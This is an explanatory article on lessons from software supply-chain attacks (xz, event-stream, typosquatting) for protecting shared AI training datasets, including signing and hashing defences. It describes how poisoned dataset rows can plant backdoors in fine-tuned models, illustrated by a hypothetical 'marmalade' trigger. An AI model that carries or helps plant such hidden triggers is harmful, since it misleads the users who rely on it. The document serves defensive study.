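# What attacks on open-source software teach about protecting shared AI datasets

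## How code packages and AI datasets are shared

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. Most programmers build their programs largely out of packages, bundles of ready-made code that other people have published. They download these from a package registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A package that a project relies on is called a dependency of that project. The software supply chain is all the people, files and services between the author of some code and its eventual user. Attackers have got into that chain many times, most famously in 2024, when someone hid a backdoor in the xz compression tools. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose.

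People who build AI models share their materials in much the same way. They upload training data to a dataset hub, a public service such as Hugging Face, and strangers download it and train models on it, largely on trust. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how models with security flaws spread from project to project, describes a supply chain for models that increasingly resembles the one for packages. Programmers have spent years building defences for packages. Whether those defences also protect datasets depends on what happens between author and user in each case.

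### A package, from its author to an installed program

The hypothetical Python package tidetable reads tide tables. Its author keeps the source code in a public repository, a folder with a record of every change. The author is also the package's maintainer, a person with the right to change and release it. Larger packages have several maintainers, and a maintainer can give that right to someone else.

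The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes the next steps. The maintainer writes a short configuration file with the package's name, version and build tool. The build tool then turns the source code into files for distribution, usually of two kinds. A source distribution contains the source code and whatever else a user needs to build the package. A wheel contains only finished files, ready to unpack. The maintainer uploads both to PyPI with a single command. Anyone can then type "pip install tidetable", and the program pip downloads one of the files and puts its contents where Python can find them.

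Users download a file called the release artifact, which may differ from the public source it is said to come from. None of the steps above compares the two. The maintainer can build the artifact on a private laptop and upload it separately, so someone who reads every line of the public repository has still not read what users install.

If tidetable has dependencies, pip fetches those as well, and then the dependencies of the dependencies. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced all the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that people use to build and run AI systems. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages in all. Anyone who runs the whole stack is trusting many people they have never heard of. PyPI also keeps growing, with more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files added in a single year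 (PyPI, 2025).

Installation can also run code. When pip installs from a source distribution, it may have to build the package on the user's machine, with a build tool the package's author chose. For years, an npm package could include scripts that ran automatically when someone installed it or anything that depended on it, so an attacker who controlled such a script did not need anyone to use the package. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, changed this. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains, install scripts now run only if the user has added them to an approved list. This is a real improvement, but it does not protect users once they run the package itself. If the malicious lines are in tidetable's ordinary code, they will still run the first time a program looks up a tide.

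### A dataset, from its author to a fine-tuned model

The company Databricks published Dolly, an instruction dataset. Developers use its pairs of requests and good answers to teach a model to follow instructions. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) lists Dolly among the datasets of curated, hand-written examples. Each row holds one pair. A row in the style of Dolly might contain the request "Name some vegetables that grow in shade" and an answer recommending lettuce and spinach. A preference dataset holds pairs of answers, one marked better than the other, and developers use it to train a model to give answers like the better ones.

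To share such a dataset, the author opens a repository on the hub and uploads the rows, along with a "dataset card" that describes them. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each repository, much as programmers do for source code. Its *datasets* library lets a user load a dataset with one line of code. Hugging Face counts 1.5 million datasets on the hub.

The user then fine-tunes a model. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text, and fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. For each row, the training program measures how likely the model was to produce the row's answer, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that answer slightly more likely. After enough rows, the model also answers requests outside the dataset in the same manner.

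Datasets rarely go straight from their creators to the model being trained. *TRIM* (2025), a paper about selecting the most useful training rows, combined the 15,011 rows of Dolly with three other public datasets to make a pool of 270,679 rows, all in the same chat format with special markers for the user's and assistant's turns. The researchers took the processed files from the repository of an earlier project, LESS, so their model learned from a version of Dolly that another team had filtered and formatted. This is a legitimate practice and saves a lot of work, but it means that trusting Databricks, which created Dolly, is not enough to establish that the training file is trustworthy.

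Other popular datasets are also built from earlier ones. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) trained models on Alpaca-Cleaned, a filtered version of the earlier Alpaca dataset, and on Tülu-v2, which mixes rows from FLAN-v2, Open Assistant and several other datasets. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares training datasets, most new open datasets for this stage of training rework existing ones, and data written from scratch is scarce.

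Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, tried to map which AI datasets were built from which others. They started with 83 influential datasets and used a group of AI agents to read the documentation, papers and blog posts behind each one and identify the datasets that had gone into it. They repeated the search for every source dataset they found, and ended with 430 datasets and 971 links between them. They needed AI agents because a dataset's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people did to it, is scattered through prose, if it exists at all. A code package, by contrast, lists its dependencies in a form that a program can read.

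Their tree also shows content travelling down these links unnoticed. Omni-Math is a set of mathematics problems for testing models, and a test loses its value if the model has trained on the questions. The creators of a training dataset called Caco-1.3M did not include Omni-Math, but Li and colleagues found 37.95% of the Omni-Math problems in it, inherited from datasets further up the tree. This was an accident, but a row planted on purpose could take the same route, and people working with datasets at the bottom of the tree would have no more reason to look for it than the creators of Caco-1.3M had.

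### Lining the two chains up

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) proposes a mapping between the software and machine learning supply chains. Training data corresponds to "a subset of the dependencies" of a piece of software, the training code to the source code, training to the build, and the finished model to the released program. The slides on the paper show the two chains in nearly identical diagrams. "Build" becomes "train", "package" becomes "model", and the registry becomes a hub, while the box for dependencies is unchanged.

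Datasets are only some of a model's dependencies. The training program relies on thousands of ordinary packages, and fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody else trained. An attacker can therefore corrupt a model by tampering with a package instead of the data, and the defences for packages apply directly to that attack.

The mapping also reflects the standpoint of the person who trains the model, for whom a dataset is a dependency. For the people who made it, the same dataset is a release that they built from their own sources with their own scripts. The difference matters because a defence may protect the dataset on its way from the hub to the user but do nothing about what went into it beforehand.

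Meiklejohn and colleagues say that training data corresponds only "roughly" to software dependencies. A dependency stays recognisable inside the program that uses it, so if tidetable turns out to contain something harmful, an engineer can find the lines that call it and remove them. Rows of training data can't be removed from a model in this way, because each row has shifted the weights slightly, together with every other row. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts, whose behaviour people can work out by reading them, from "trained" artifacts, such as models, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. A dataset doesn't fit neatly into either category, because anyone can read it but its effects appear only later, in a trained artifact.

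### Harmful code and harmful content

A dataset can do harm in two quite different ways, and people who write about "malicious datasets" do not always say which they mean.

One way a shared dataset can harm its users is through code that runs when somebody loads or processes it. Suppose a dataset of gardening questions comes with a loading script, a small program that unpacks the rows. The script unpacks them but also creates an empty file called hello.txt on the user's desktop. Even if every gardening answer is excellent, a stranger's program has written to the user's disk, and a program that can do that can usually read files there too.

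Such scripts were once a normal part of the Hugging Face hub. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined 176,386 datasets there and found that 6,578 had a loading script, which the *datasets* library ran by default when a user loaded the data. The paper identified nine malicious scripts. One stole saved passwords and cookies from Chrome, and another sent details of the user's machine and its running programs to a remote server. Nine is not many, and some of the code that the paper's scanner flagged across models and datasets proved on manual review to be harmless demonstrations by other researchers, but a malicious script can steal passwords in a single run.

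Hugging Face eventually dropped support for loading scripts entirely in version 4.0.0 of the library, out by July 2025, according to the release notes that NewReleases reproduces. It had already switched off its online data viewer for datasets that used scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. After the change, NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a well-known set of test questions for AI assistants, would no longer load, and the reply was that its maintainer had no time to convert it. Converting a dataset meant storing its rows in a plain format such as Parquet, which holds a table of data and no program.

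Hugging Face could restrict code more than npm did, because a table of questions and answers doesn't need a program. The npm registry had to let users approve install scripts, since some packages need them, and it could never forbid packages from containing code. Some danger remains, because people still use older versions of the library and model repositories can still carry custom code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how loading such a model with the "trust_remote_code" setting on lets the repository run any Python code with the same privileges as the user's other programs.

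The other kind of harm comes from content that changes what a model learns. Suppose the gardening dataset is a plain table with no script, and an attacker has added some rows in which the request mentions marmalade and an otherwise sensible answer ends with "Ahoy". Loading the table doesn't harm anyone's computer, but a model fine-tuned on it may learn to say "Ahoy" whenever marmalade comes up and behave normally the rest of the time. Placing training examples so that models trained on them behave as the attacker wants is called poisoning. The resulting habit is a backdoor in the model, and "marmalade" is its trigger, the condition that activates it. An attacker could use the same method to teach a model a harmful habit.

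A dataset row can contain computer code, but loading the row does not run that code. Many instruction datasets include programming questions, and an attacker could supply answers that contain a subtle security flaw. A model trained on those answers could then write the same flaw into somebody's software.

These two harms affect different people at different times. A malicious loading script harms whoever loads the dataset, as soon as they load it, and it has to contain instructions that a specialist could in principle find and recognise. Poisoned rows do nothing until someone has trained a model on them, and the victims are that model's users, who may never have heard of the dataset. Before training, a specialist who inspects the rows may find only ordinary-looking text.

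Programmers built their defences to stop harmful code. They hash files (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes), sign releases to show who approved them, vet maintainers, rebuild programs from source to compare the results, scan uploads for malware, and remove bad releases from the registry. Which of these defences address harmful code in a dataset, which address harmful content, and which address neither?

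## Three attacks on open-source software and what exposed them

Each of those defences counters some way of getting harmful code to users, and three well-documented kinds of attack cover many of these. The attacker behind the xz backdoor did more than a year of useful work to become a maintainer, then waited about another year before planting anything. The attacker who took over event-stream needed only an email and a few small improvements. Attackers who use typosquatting don't need anyone's trust. They publish their own package under a name close to that of a popular one and wait for people to install it by mistake.

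### xz: becoming the maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008, and maintained the tools for years, alone and unpaid. They were also used nearly everywhere. A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, is an operating system assembled from thousands of open-source packages. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the programs that install those packages use xz.

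On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a patch, a proposed change to the project's files, that added settings for text editors. More patches followed, which seem fine even in retrospect, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Collin began merging them in early 2022.

Then strangers began to complain. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" wrote to the list that patches sat there for years, although Collin had by then accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future. Kumar complained again, writing, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was an "unpaid hobby project".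 Ens wrote that he was sorry to hear it, "but the community desires more", and suggested passing one of the two versions on to somebody else. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably not real people. The journalist Brian Krebs noted that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (Corbet, 2024) reports a widespread belief that the accounts were sock puppets, false identities created to bully Collin into taking on a second maintainer. Nobody has proved who was behind them.

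By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could change the source code directly, and by March 2023 was building releases. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's 1,020 commits (recorded changes) and labelled the lines each one changed. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, which are useful, always needed and rarely reviewed closely. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and moved the project to GitHub, which gave the attacker ownership of its repository there. Bug reports started going to Jia Tan's address as well as Collin's.

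Only eight commits were malicious. The earliest dates from 22 January 2024, almost 27 months after that first patch, so a suspicious colleague would have found little until the last two months.

In June 2023 a contributor called "Hans Jansen" submitted code that used ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose between several versions of a function as a program starts. The code made xz slightly faster, but it also gave the later backdoor a place to hook in. In July Jia Tan turned ifunc off in the version of xz that Google's free bug-hunting service, OSS-Fuzz, was testing, and gave a technical reason for it. Jansen then disappeared until March 2024, when he returned to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored release. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the ifunc code was an honest improvement that the attacker exploited or part of the plan, though Jansen's return makes the innocent explanation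 harder to believe.

### xz: the hidden code and the slow logins

Jia Tan hid the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm, among the project's test files. A compression program needs odd test files, including damaged ones, to check that it can handle them. People can't read such files as text. According to a note in the test folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many had been made by hand, so there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several new test files. Two of them, plausibly named bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma, held the backdoor.

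These files did nothing until other code unpacked them, and Jia Tan kept that code out of Git, the system that holds the project's public source and its history. The code was only in the release artifact, the archive of source files that Jia Tan built by hand and uploaded the next day as version 5.6.0. The archive contained an altered copy of a common build script, build-to-host.m4. Przymus and Durieux explain that a release archive of this kind normally differs from the Git version, because the maintainer's tools add generated files so that others don't have to generate them. One more script among these files therefore did not look unusual. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the malicious archives.

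When a distribution built its xz package from this archive, the following happened:

1. The altered script first made sure that it was in the right place: a 64-bit Linux machine with the usual build tools, in the middle of building a Debian or Red Hat style package. If it was anywhere else it stopped, which probably helped to keep it from curious people who built xz for themselves.
2. It read the "corrupt" test file and swapped certain characters for others. This repaired the damage, and the file then decompressed into another script.
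3. That script unpacked the second test file, in several more steps, into a piece of compiled code.
4. The build joined this code to liblzma, the library through which other programs use xz.

The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH itself doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify it to notify systemd, the program that starts and stops services, when it is ready. That modification loads a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma. The attacker therefore reached one of the most carefully guarded programs on a server through a dependency of a dependency, which OpenSSH's developers had never chosen.

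Once loaded, the backdoor replaced the function that checks a certain kind of digital signature during login. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in, while the server behaved normally for everyone else. A separate act of sabotage required no hidden files. According to Collin's review of the commits on Tukaani, the project's own site, one change to a build file included a stray full stop at the start of a line. The full stop caused one way of building xz to silently leave out Landlock, a protection that limits what a program can access.

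Version 5.6.0 reached Debian's unstable branch within two days and its testing branch on 5 March. Fedora's development versions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a distribution that adopts new releases as they come out, also shipped backdoored versions. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora packager to speed up its inclusion there.

The attacker had reason to hurry. On 29 February a developer had proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of an effort to slim the library down, and systemd accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the attacker would have lost this route into OpenSSH. Hints of the plan had appeared in January, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that they pushed the attacker to act sooner.

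The first symptom appeared on 4 March, when users of Red Hat's distributions reported errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for misuse of memory. The errors pointed to the backdoor's entry point. On 8 March, Jia Tan added a supposed fix as a distraction. The real fix followed on 9 March, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files, saying that the originals had used random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

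Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the backdoor at the end of that month. Commenting as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he explained that he was measuring the speed of some software and wanted the machine quiet. He noticed OpenSSH processes using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed at once, for reasons such as wrong usernames. The popular version of the story, in which his logins felt slow, is a little different. He traced the time to liblzma, in code that his tools could not name, and then remembered an odd Valgrind complaint from his automated tests a few weeks earlier. He wrote that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences."

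Freund's public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the bad update and 0.807 seconds after it. The extra half-second came from the backdoor searching the program's memory for the function it was meant to replace. Freund at first assumed that someone had compromised Debian's copy of the package, but later found that the problem was in the official release.

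Freund's message came 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent. Corbet also gives some credit to the setting, since Freund could trace a half-second delay through several other people's programs because all of them were open to him. Both accounts seem right. Still, if the backdoor had searched memory slightly faster, it might have stayed hidden for months.

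Collin then had to review nearly three years of a colleague's work. He judged most of it good, apart from the malicious commits, and published clean releases on 29 May. The two test files are still in the project's Git history but are harmless without the script that unpacked them. Corbet had asked in April why projects ship archives whose contents aren't in their repositories, and whether reproducible builds could catch such changes.

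### event-stream: a package for the asking

Six years earlier, another attacker had needed far less effort to become a maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package that helps programs handle data piece by piece as it arrives. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had published hundreds of packages. He had not released a new version of this one for about two years, but it still received some 1.5 million downloads a week. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) counted 3,931 other packages that relied on it.

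In the late summer of 2018, a user called right9ctrl wrote to Tarr and offered to take over event-stream. eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks* quotes Tarr as saying "so I gave it to him". Many people were angry with Tarr about this. He pointed out in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018) that npm developers had shared publishing rights with helpful strangers since the early days, and that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package" once it has stopped being fun. He had written event-stream to learn something and had since moved on, but thousands of projects still used it.

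Maintainer exhaustion explains the event-stream attack better than the xz attack. Tarr no longer used the event-stream package and had little reason to check on whoever took it over. Corbet doubts that exhaustion is the whole explanation for xz, since well-paid and well-rested maintainers also welcome help, and an attacker willing to wait could win the trust of many of them.

Accounts of what came next disagree about the dates. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in a catalogue kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, puts the decisive release on 4 September. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) gives 9 September, and npm ran the registry. Snyk's chronology agrees with npm and explains the likely source of the confusion, since right9ctrl made several harmless changes on 4 and 5 September. The order of events was this:

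- On 5 August an npm user called "Antonio Macias" published a new package, flatmap-stream. It was harmless.
- On 9 September right9ctrl released event-stream 3.3.6, which had flatmap-stream as a new dependency. That was still harmless.
- On 16 September right9ctrl removed the dependency again and released the result as version 4.0.0.
- On 5 October flatmap-stream 0.1.1 appeared, and this version contained the malicious code.

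The third step worked because of how npm chooses versions. A project can specify an exact version of a dependency or accept any later one that should be compatible. Many projects specified event-stream 3.3.5 or anything compatible with it, so they received 3.3.6 automatically. They did not receive 4.0.0, because a change in the first number signals that something may break. Version 3.3.6 specified flatmap-stream 0.1.0 or anything compatible, so from 5 October installing it also installed the malicious 0.1.1. By then, the current source of event-stream no longer mentioned flatmap-stream, so anyone who checked the latest code would have found it clean, while new installations of the older version were fetching the malware.

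The source of flatmap-stream was no more help. The package included a minified file, which is code that programmers have stripped of spaces, comments and meaningful names to save space, making it hard to read. According to CNCF's account, the copy on GitHub looked innocent, but the copy in the published npm package contained extra code. The registry did not require the two to match.

npm's analysis describes what the extra code did. It opened a file disguised as test data, which held encrypted text, and tried to decrypt it. For a key it used the one-line description of whatever project was being built. In almost every project this produced nonsense, and the code gave up quietly. It worked only if the description was "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", which belonged to Copay, a wallet app for the digital currency Bitcoin. The key was never in the package at all, so investigators who had the malicious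 code in front of them still couldn't read its main part. A user called maths22 finally got in by trying the descriptions of npm packages, one after another, until one of them fitted.

When Copay's developers built a release of their app, the decrypted code inserted more code into another package the app used, which read barcodes. The inserted code ran on customers' devices and looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, a related currency. It sent those accounts' private keys, which let anyone who has them spend the money, to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Copay at first believed it had not released any app containing the malicious code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 all contained it.

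An outdated function exposed the attack. The malicious code used it to decrypt its payload, but the developers of Node.js, the system on which most npm packages run, had marked it as one to avoid, and a program that calls such a function may print a warning. The code had to attempt the decryption in every project to determine whether it was in Copay, so the warning also appeared to programmers who had nothing to do with Bitcoin. On 29 October one of them, Jayden Seric, reported it as an ordinary bug to the makers of nodemon, a tool that restarts a program when its files change.

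Three weeks passed before someone worked out where the message came from. On 20 November, a user called FallingSnow wrote on event-stream's public page that they suspected malicious code had been injected. Tarr could do nothing about it because he had given up his right to publish the package. npm's security team heard about the problem only on the morning of 26 November, but then acted quickly. According to The Register (2018), npm removed flatmap-stream at 9:18 Pacific time and took control of event-stream shortly after 9:30.

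The malicious version had been available for 52 days, and the warning had been public for 28 of them. Snyk puts downloads in that period at 8 million, and CNCF at over 12 million. The code did nothing on nearly all of those machines, so neither figure is a good measure of the damage, but they show how many people the attacker could have harmed with a less narrowly targeted payload.

### Look-alike names

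Typosquatting takes far less preparation. An attacker uploads malware under a name such as "reqeusts" and waits for someone to mistype "requests", a popular Python package. The attacker doesn't need to compromise the genuine package or deceive its maintainer.

For a bachelor's thesis in 2015 and 2016, Nikolai Tschacher measured how well misleading package names get people to install the wrong software. He uploaded 214 packages with such names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the language Ruby. Some names were mistakes that a person might make, such as "coffe-script" for "coffee-script". A program generated others by changing single letters. A third group used correctly spelled names, such as "urllib2". Python already included that module, so users didn't need to install it, and nobody had claimed its name on PyPI. Each package contained a small program that ran during installation,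 sent some basic facts about the machine to a university server and displayed a warning that the user had probably installed the wrong package.

As LWN reports, more than 17,000 different internet addresses contacted the server over roughly two months. PyPI accounted for 15,221 of them, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. About 43% of the installations ran with administrator rights, which would have given real malware full control of the machine. A typical package caught few people, but "urllib2" alone caught 3,929 in less than two weeks. A squatter who wants many victims therefore has to find the few names that people often get wrong, and Tschacher showed a way to find them. His program collected past installation commands from some of the machines, and these contained mistakes that he had not thought of.

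A later, smaller experiment with a single misspelled name had a similar result. A programmer known as tweedge uploaded an empty package to PyPI called "ntlk", which swaps two letters in NLTK, the name of a toolkit for processing human language. In about seven months, it had 28,839 installations from 10,938 addresses. PyPI then removed it because the registry forbids typosquatting, even with harmless packages.

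Real attacks have often done more harm than these experiments. On 19 July 2017 a user called hacktask published a batch of packages on npm, including "crossenv", named to resemble the popular package "cross-env". When installed, crossenv sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in them. On 1 August someone alerted npm on Twitter, and npm removed about 40 packages.

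"crossenv" had 679 downloads by then, but npm explained that other servers automatically copy everything on the registry. This gives any new package 30 or 40 downloads per version, and hacktask had published 16 versions. npm estimated that there were at most 50 real installations in almost two weeks. The same caution applies to download counts for any malicious package, and there is no reason to expect the counts on a dataset hub to be more accurate.

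By 2024 attackers had automated these attacks. Kamil Mankowski, a developer at Austria's computer emergency team who hunts for malicious packages as a sideline, followed one campaign on PyPI as it happened and described it in CERT.at's *Hobby hunter notes* (2024). It began on the evening of 26 March with a package called "schubismomv3", whose author seemed to be testing the malware in public by releasing one version after another. PyPI took the package down about half an hour after the first complete version appeared, but many others followed. The first had names like "insanepackagev1434", which nobody would install by accident, but later ones imitated the names of popular packages, such as "reqzests", "requetsa" and "coloramza". On Windows machines the installation script stole browser passwords and cookies, searched for documents whose names suggested valuable contents, and tried to replace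 one brand of cryptocurrency wallet with a modified copy.

There were more than 500 of these packages by the early hours of 28 March. TechTarget reports that the security company Check Point also found over 500, in two waves. At 02:16 UTC that day, PyPI, the main Python registry, stopped accepting new users and new projects. Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024) lists the incident as resolved at 12:56. The attack therefore also kept legitimate newcomers out of the registry for ten hours and forty minutes.

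Mankowski was not very worried by the malware, because it ran at installation and contacted an outside server, which are among the first things anyone examining a package checks for. He thought its chances of getting into a real system were slim to negligible, and he compared such campaigns to the flu. The serious threats, he wrote, were well-hidden backdoors in popular libraries that activated only under very specific conditions. He published this on 28 March 2024, the same day Freund privately alerted Debian to the xz backdoor.

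### The cases side by side

| Case | How the attacker got in | Where the harmful code was | Time available | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz, 2021–2024 | More than a year of useful work, plus pressure on the maintainer | Test files, with the unpacking script only in the release artifact | 34 days | High processor use during failed logins |
| event-stream, 2018 | Asked the maintainer for the package | A new dependency's published file, which differed from its GitHub copy | 52 days | An unexplained warning in other programs |
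| Tschacher's experiment, 2015–2016 | Look-alike and unclaimed names | Installation script (harmless) | About two months | Its own message to the user |
| crossenv, 2017 | Look-alike names | Installation script | 13 days | A user's report to npm |
| PyPI wave, March 2024 | Hundreds of throwaway and look-alike names | Installation script | Under two days | People watching new uploads |

In xz and event-stream, the file that users downloaded differed from the public source. Someone reading the source would have found two unreadable test files in xz and nothing in event-stream. Datasets are vulnerable to the same attack, perhaps more than software is, because many people train on copies that someone else has processed.

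Both backdoors were also discovered because running software behaved oddly, a side effect of each attacker's precautions. The xz code was slow because it searched memory for the one function it targeted, and the event-stream code triggered warnings everywhere it ran because it had to test whether it was inside Copay. Poisoned rows give the people who download them no such clue, because nothing in a plain table of text runs.

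## Three views on whether software defences carry over to datasets

The defences used for packages can still help protect datasets despite the lack of a warning, but people disagree about how much they can do. Some think that datasets need much the same protection as packages and that the hubs should provide it soon. Others think that the guarantees programmers rely on no longer hold once a model has learned from the data. A third group, writing mostly about open-source software, puts more weight on who maintains a project and how quickly they respond to problems.

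### Protecting datasets the way programmers protect packages

Meiklejohn and colleagues start from the fact that users of a model hub have to take almost everything on faith. Publishers normally describe a model on a "model card", and nothing stops them from lying on it. Users also can't tell whether the file on the hub is the one the publisher meant to put there. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload files under other people's names. The same problems apply to a dataset and its card.

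Their remedy comes from web security. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, one of the companies that issue the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list every certificate and that nobody can edit unnoticed. A company can check the logs for certificates for its own site that it never requested. This makes it hard to issue a false certificate in secret, though it doesn't prevent anyone from issuing one. Meiklejohn and colleagues think making attacks hard to hide is the realistic goal for model hubs too, since preventing such attacks by technical means is "difficult, if not impossible".

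Publishers would therefore sign each release and record the signature in a public log, and users could confirm that they had the same version as everyone else. If someone used a stolen token to replace the gardening dataset, either the signature check would fail or the real author could find a release in the log that she hadn't made.

The paper and the practical work around it are mainly about models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project for signing models, on the grounds that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that uses it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoned datasets among the growing risks to which the industry is responding. Maruseac also helped write the paper with Meiklejohn, so the two endorsements are not independent. Datasets were still a future goal when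 Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April. In July, the SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) extended the method to datasets.

Government agencies have applied the same thinking directly to data. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partners, including the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA, recommend hashes to detect altered data, a signature from whoever makes each revision, and a permanent record of changes. They also want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious at publication.

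Their best example is an attack called split-view poisoning. Some very large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves. When the owner of one of those addresses lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and put a different picture there. According to the agencies, enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively often cost about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. A hash of each original picture defeats the attack, because the replacement doesn't match and the user can discard it. This ordinary software defence keeps poisoned content from reaching a model without anyone having to work out what the content would have taught it.

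The agencies also describe a case where hashing doesn't help. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text at known times, twice a month, so an attacker can time malicious edits to be copied before other editors notice them. By one estimate, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The poisoned copy would still match its hash, because the edits were already in the text when the hash was computed. The agencies suggest holding edits for review before each copy, but they admit that reviewers will struggle to catch subtle edits that look valid, and they call filtering malicious training data "a best-effort endeavor".

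Meiklejohn and colleagues consider three objections to their own proposal: supply-chain attacks aren't the most urgent problem for open models, the tools are still changing too fast to build on, and any workable solution would add too much overhead. The objection about overhead has not held up well. On a powerful machine, they hashed and signed a 14-gigabyte model in 1.36 seconds and the largest model they tried, at nearly 2,300 gigabytes, in about 32 minutes. Most instruction datasets are far smaller than either. Meiklejohn and colleagues answer the objection about changing tools by putting signing in the hubs, so that it doesn't depend on any particular training software. For models, at least, that no longer looks premature. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

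The complaint about urgency is harder to answer because it depends on how attackers get in. Signing helps most when an outsider swaps a file, but the attackers behind xz and event-stream were maintainers with permission to publish, and Jia Tan signed the malicious xz archives. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that users cannot learn from a signature what a model does or how its publisher produced it, and they warn that such measures could become a "check-box exercise".

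They also propose a safeguard for training data. A developer would publish a short cryptographic summary of all the data behind a model, and could later prove whether a particular row was in it without revealing the rest. Someone who discovered the marmalade rows could then ask developers whether they had trained on them. Building such a summary for 100 million entries took 96 seconds in a test. However, a dishonest developer could summarise one dataset and train on another, a problem they leave for future work.

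### Why the guarantees may fail after training

Cesarano and Monperrus begin by claiming that software's integrity mechanisms "do not transfer to AI systems". The mechanisms they cite include reproducible builds, which give exactly the same output each time they are repeated from the same source, and signed attestations, which are statements about how, where or from what a file was made.

Their argument rests on the difference between symbolic artifacts, such as scripts, which people can understand by reading them, and trained artifacts, such as models, which they can't. Trained artifacts also include adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves), compressed copies of models, and blends of several models. Cesarano and Monperrus trace four gaps to this difference. They are writing about whole AI systems, and the gaps look rather different for a dataset.

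The verifiability gap concerns whether an outsider can check that an artifact is what its producer claims. A stranger can rebuild a reproducible program and compare hashes. But retraining a model produces slightly different weights even when nobody has cheated, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. An attacker who broke into a training cluster could therefore release a backdoored model with valid attestations. A finished dataset is much easier to check. Two people can compare their copies of the gardening dataset row by row, and if the author filtered it with a simple published script, others can run the script on the same raw data and expect the same file. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves recommend using hashes to check repeatable steps such as data preparation, and keeping more elaborate assurances for training.

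The versioning gap is the difficulty of fixing an exact combination of parts and returning to it later. An adapter needs the exact model it was trained with, but no package manager enforces this. Providers of models used over the internet may also change them without telling customers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The gap hardly affects downloaded datasets, because existing tools can save a fixed snapshot and developers can record which one a training run used.

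Observability means being able to notice a change in behaviour and trace it to the component that caused it. A mismatched package often crashes a program and produces an error message that points to the fault, while an AI system with a bad component keeps giving plausible answers. Datasets have the same problem. A model that had learned the marmalade habit would run at normal speed and report no errors, and its owner might hear about the habit only from a puzzled user.

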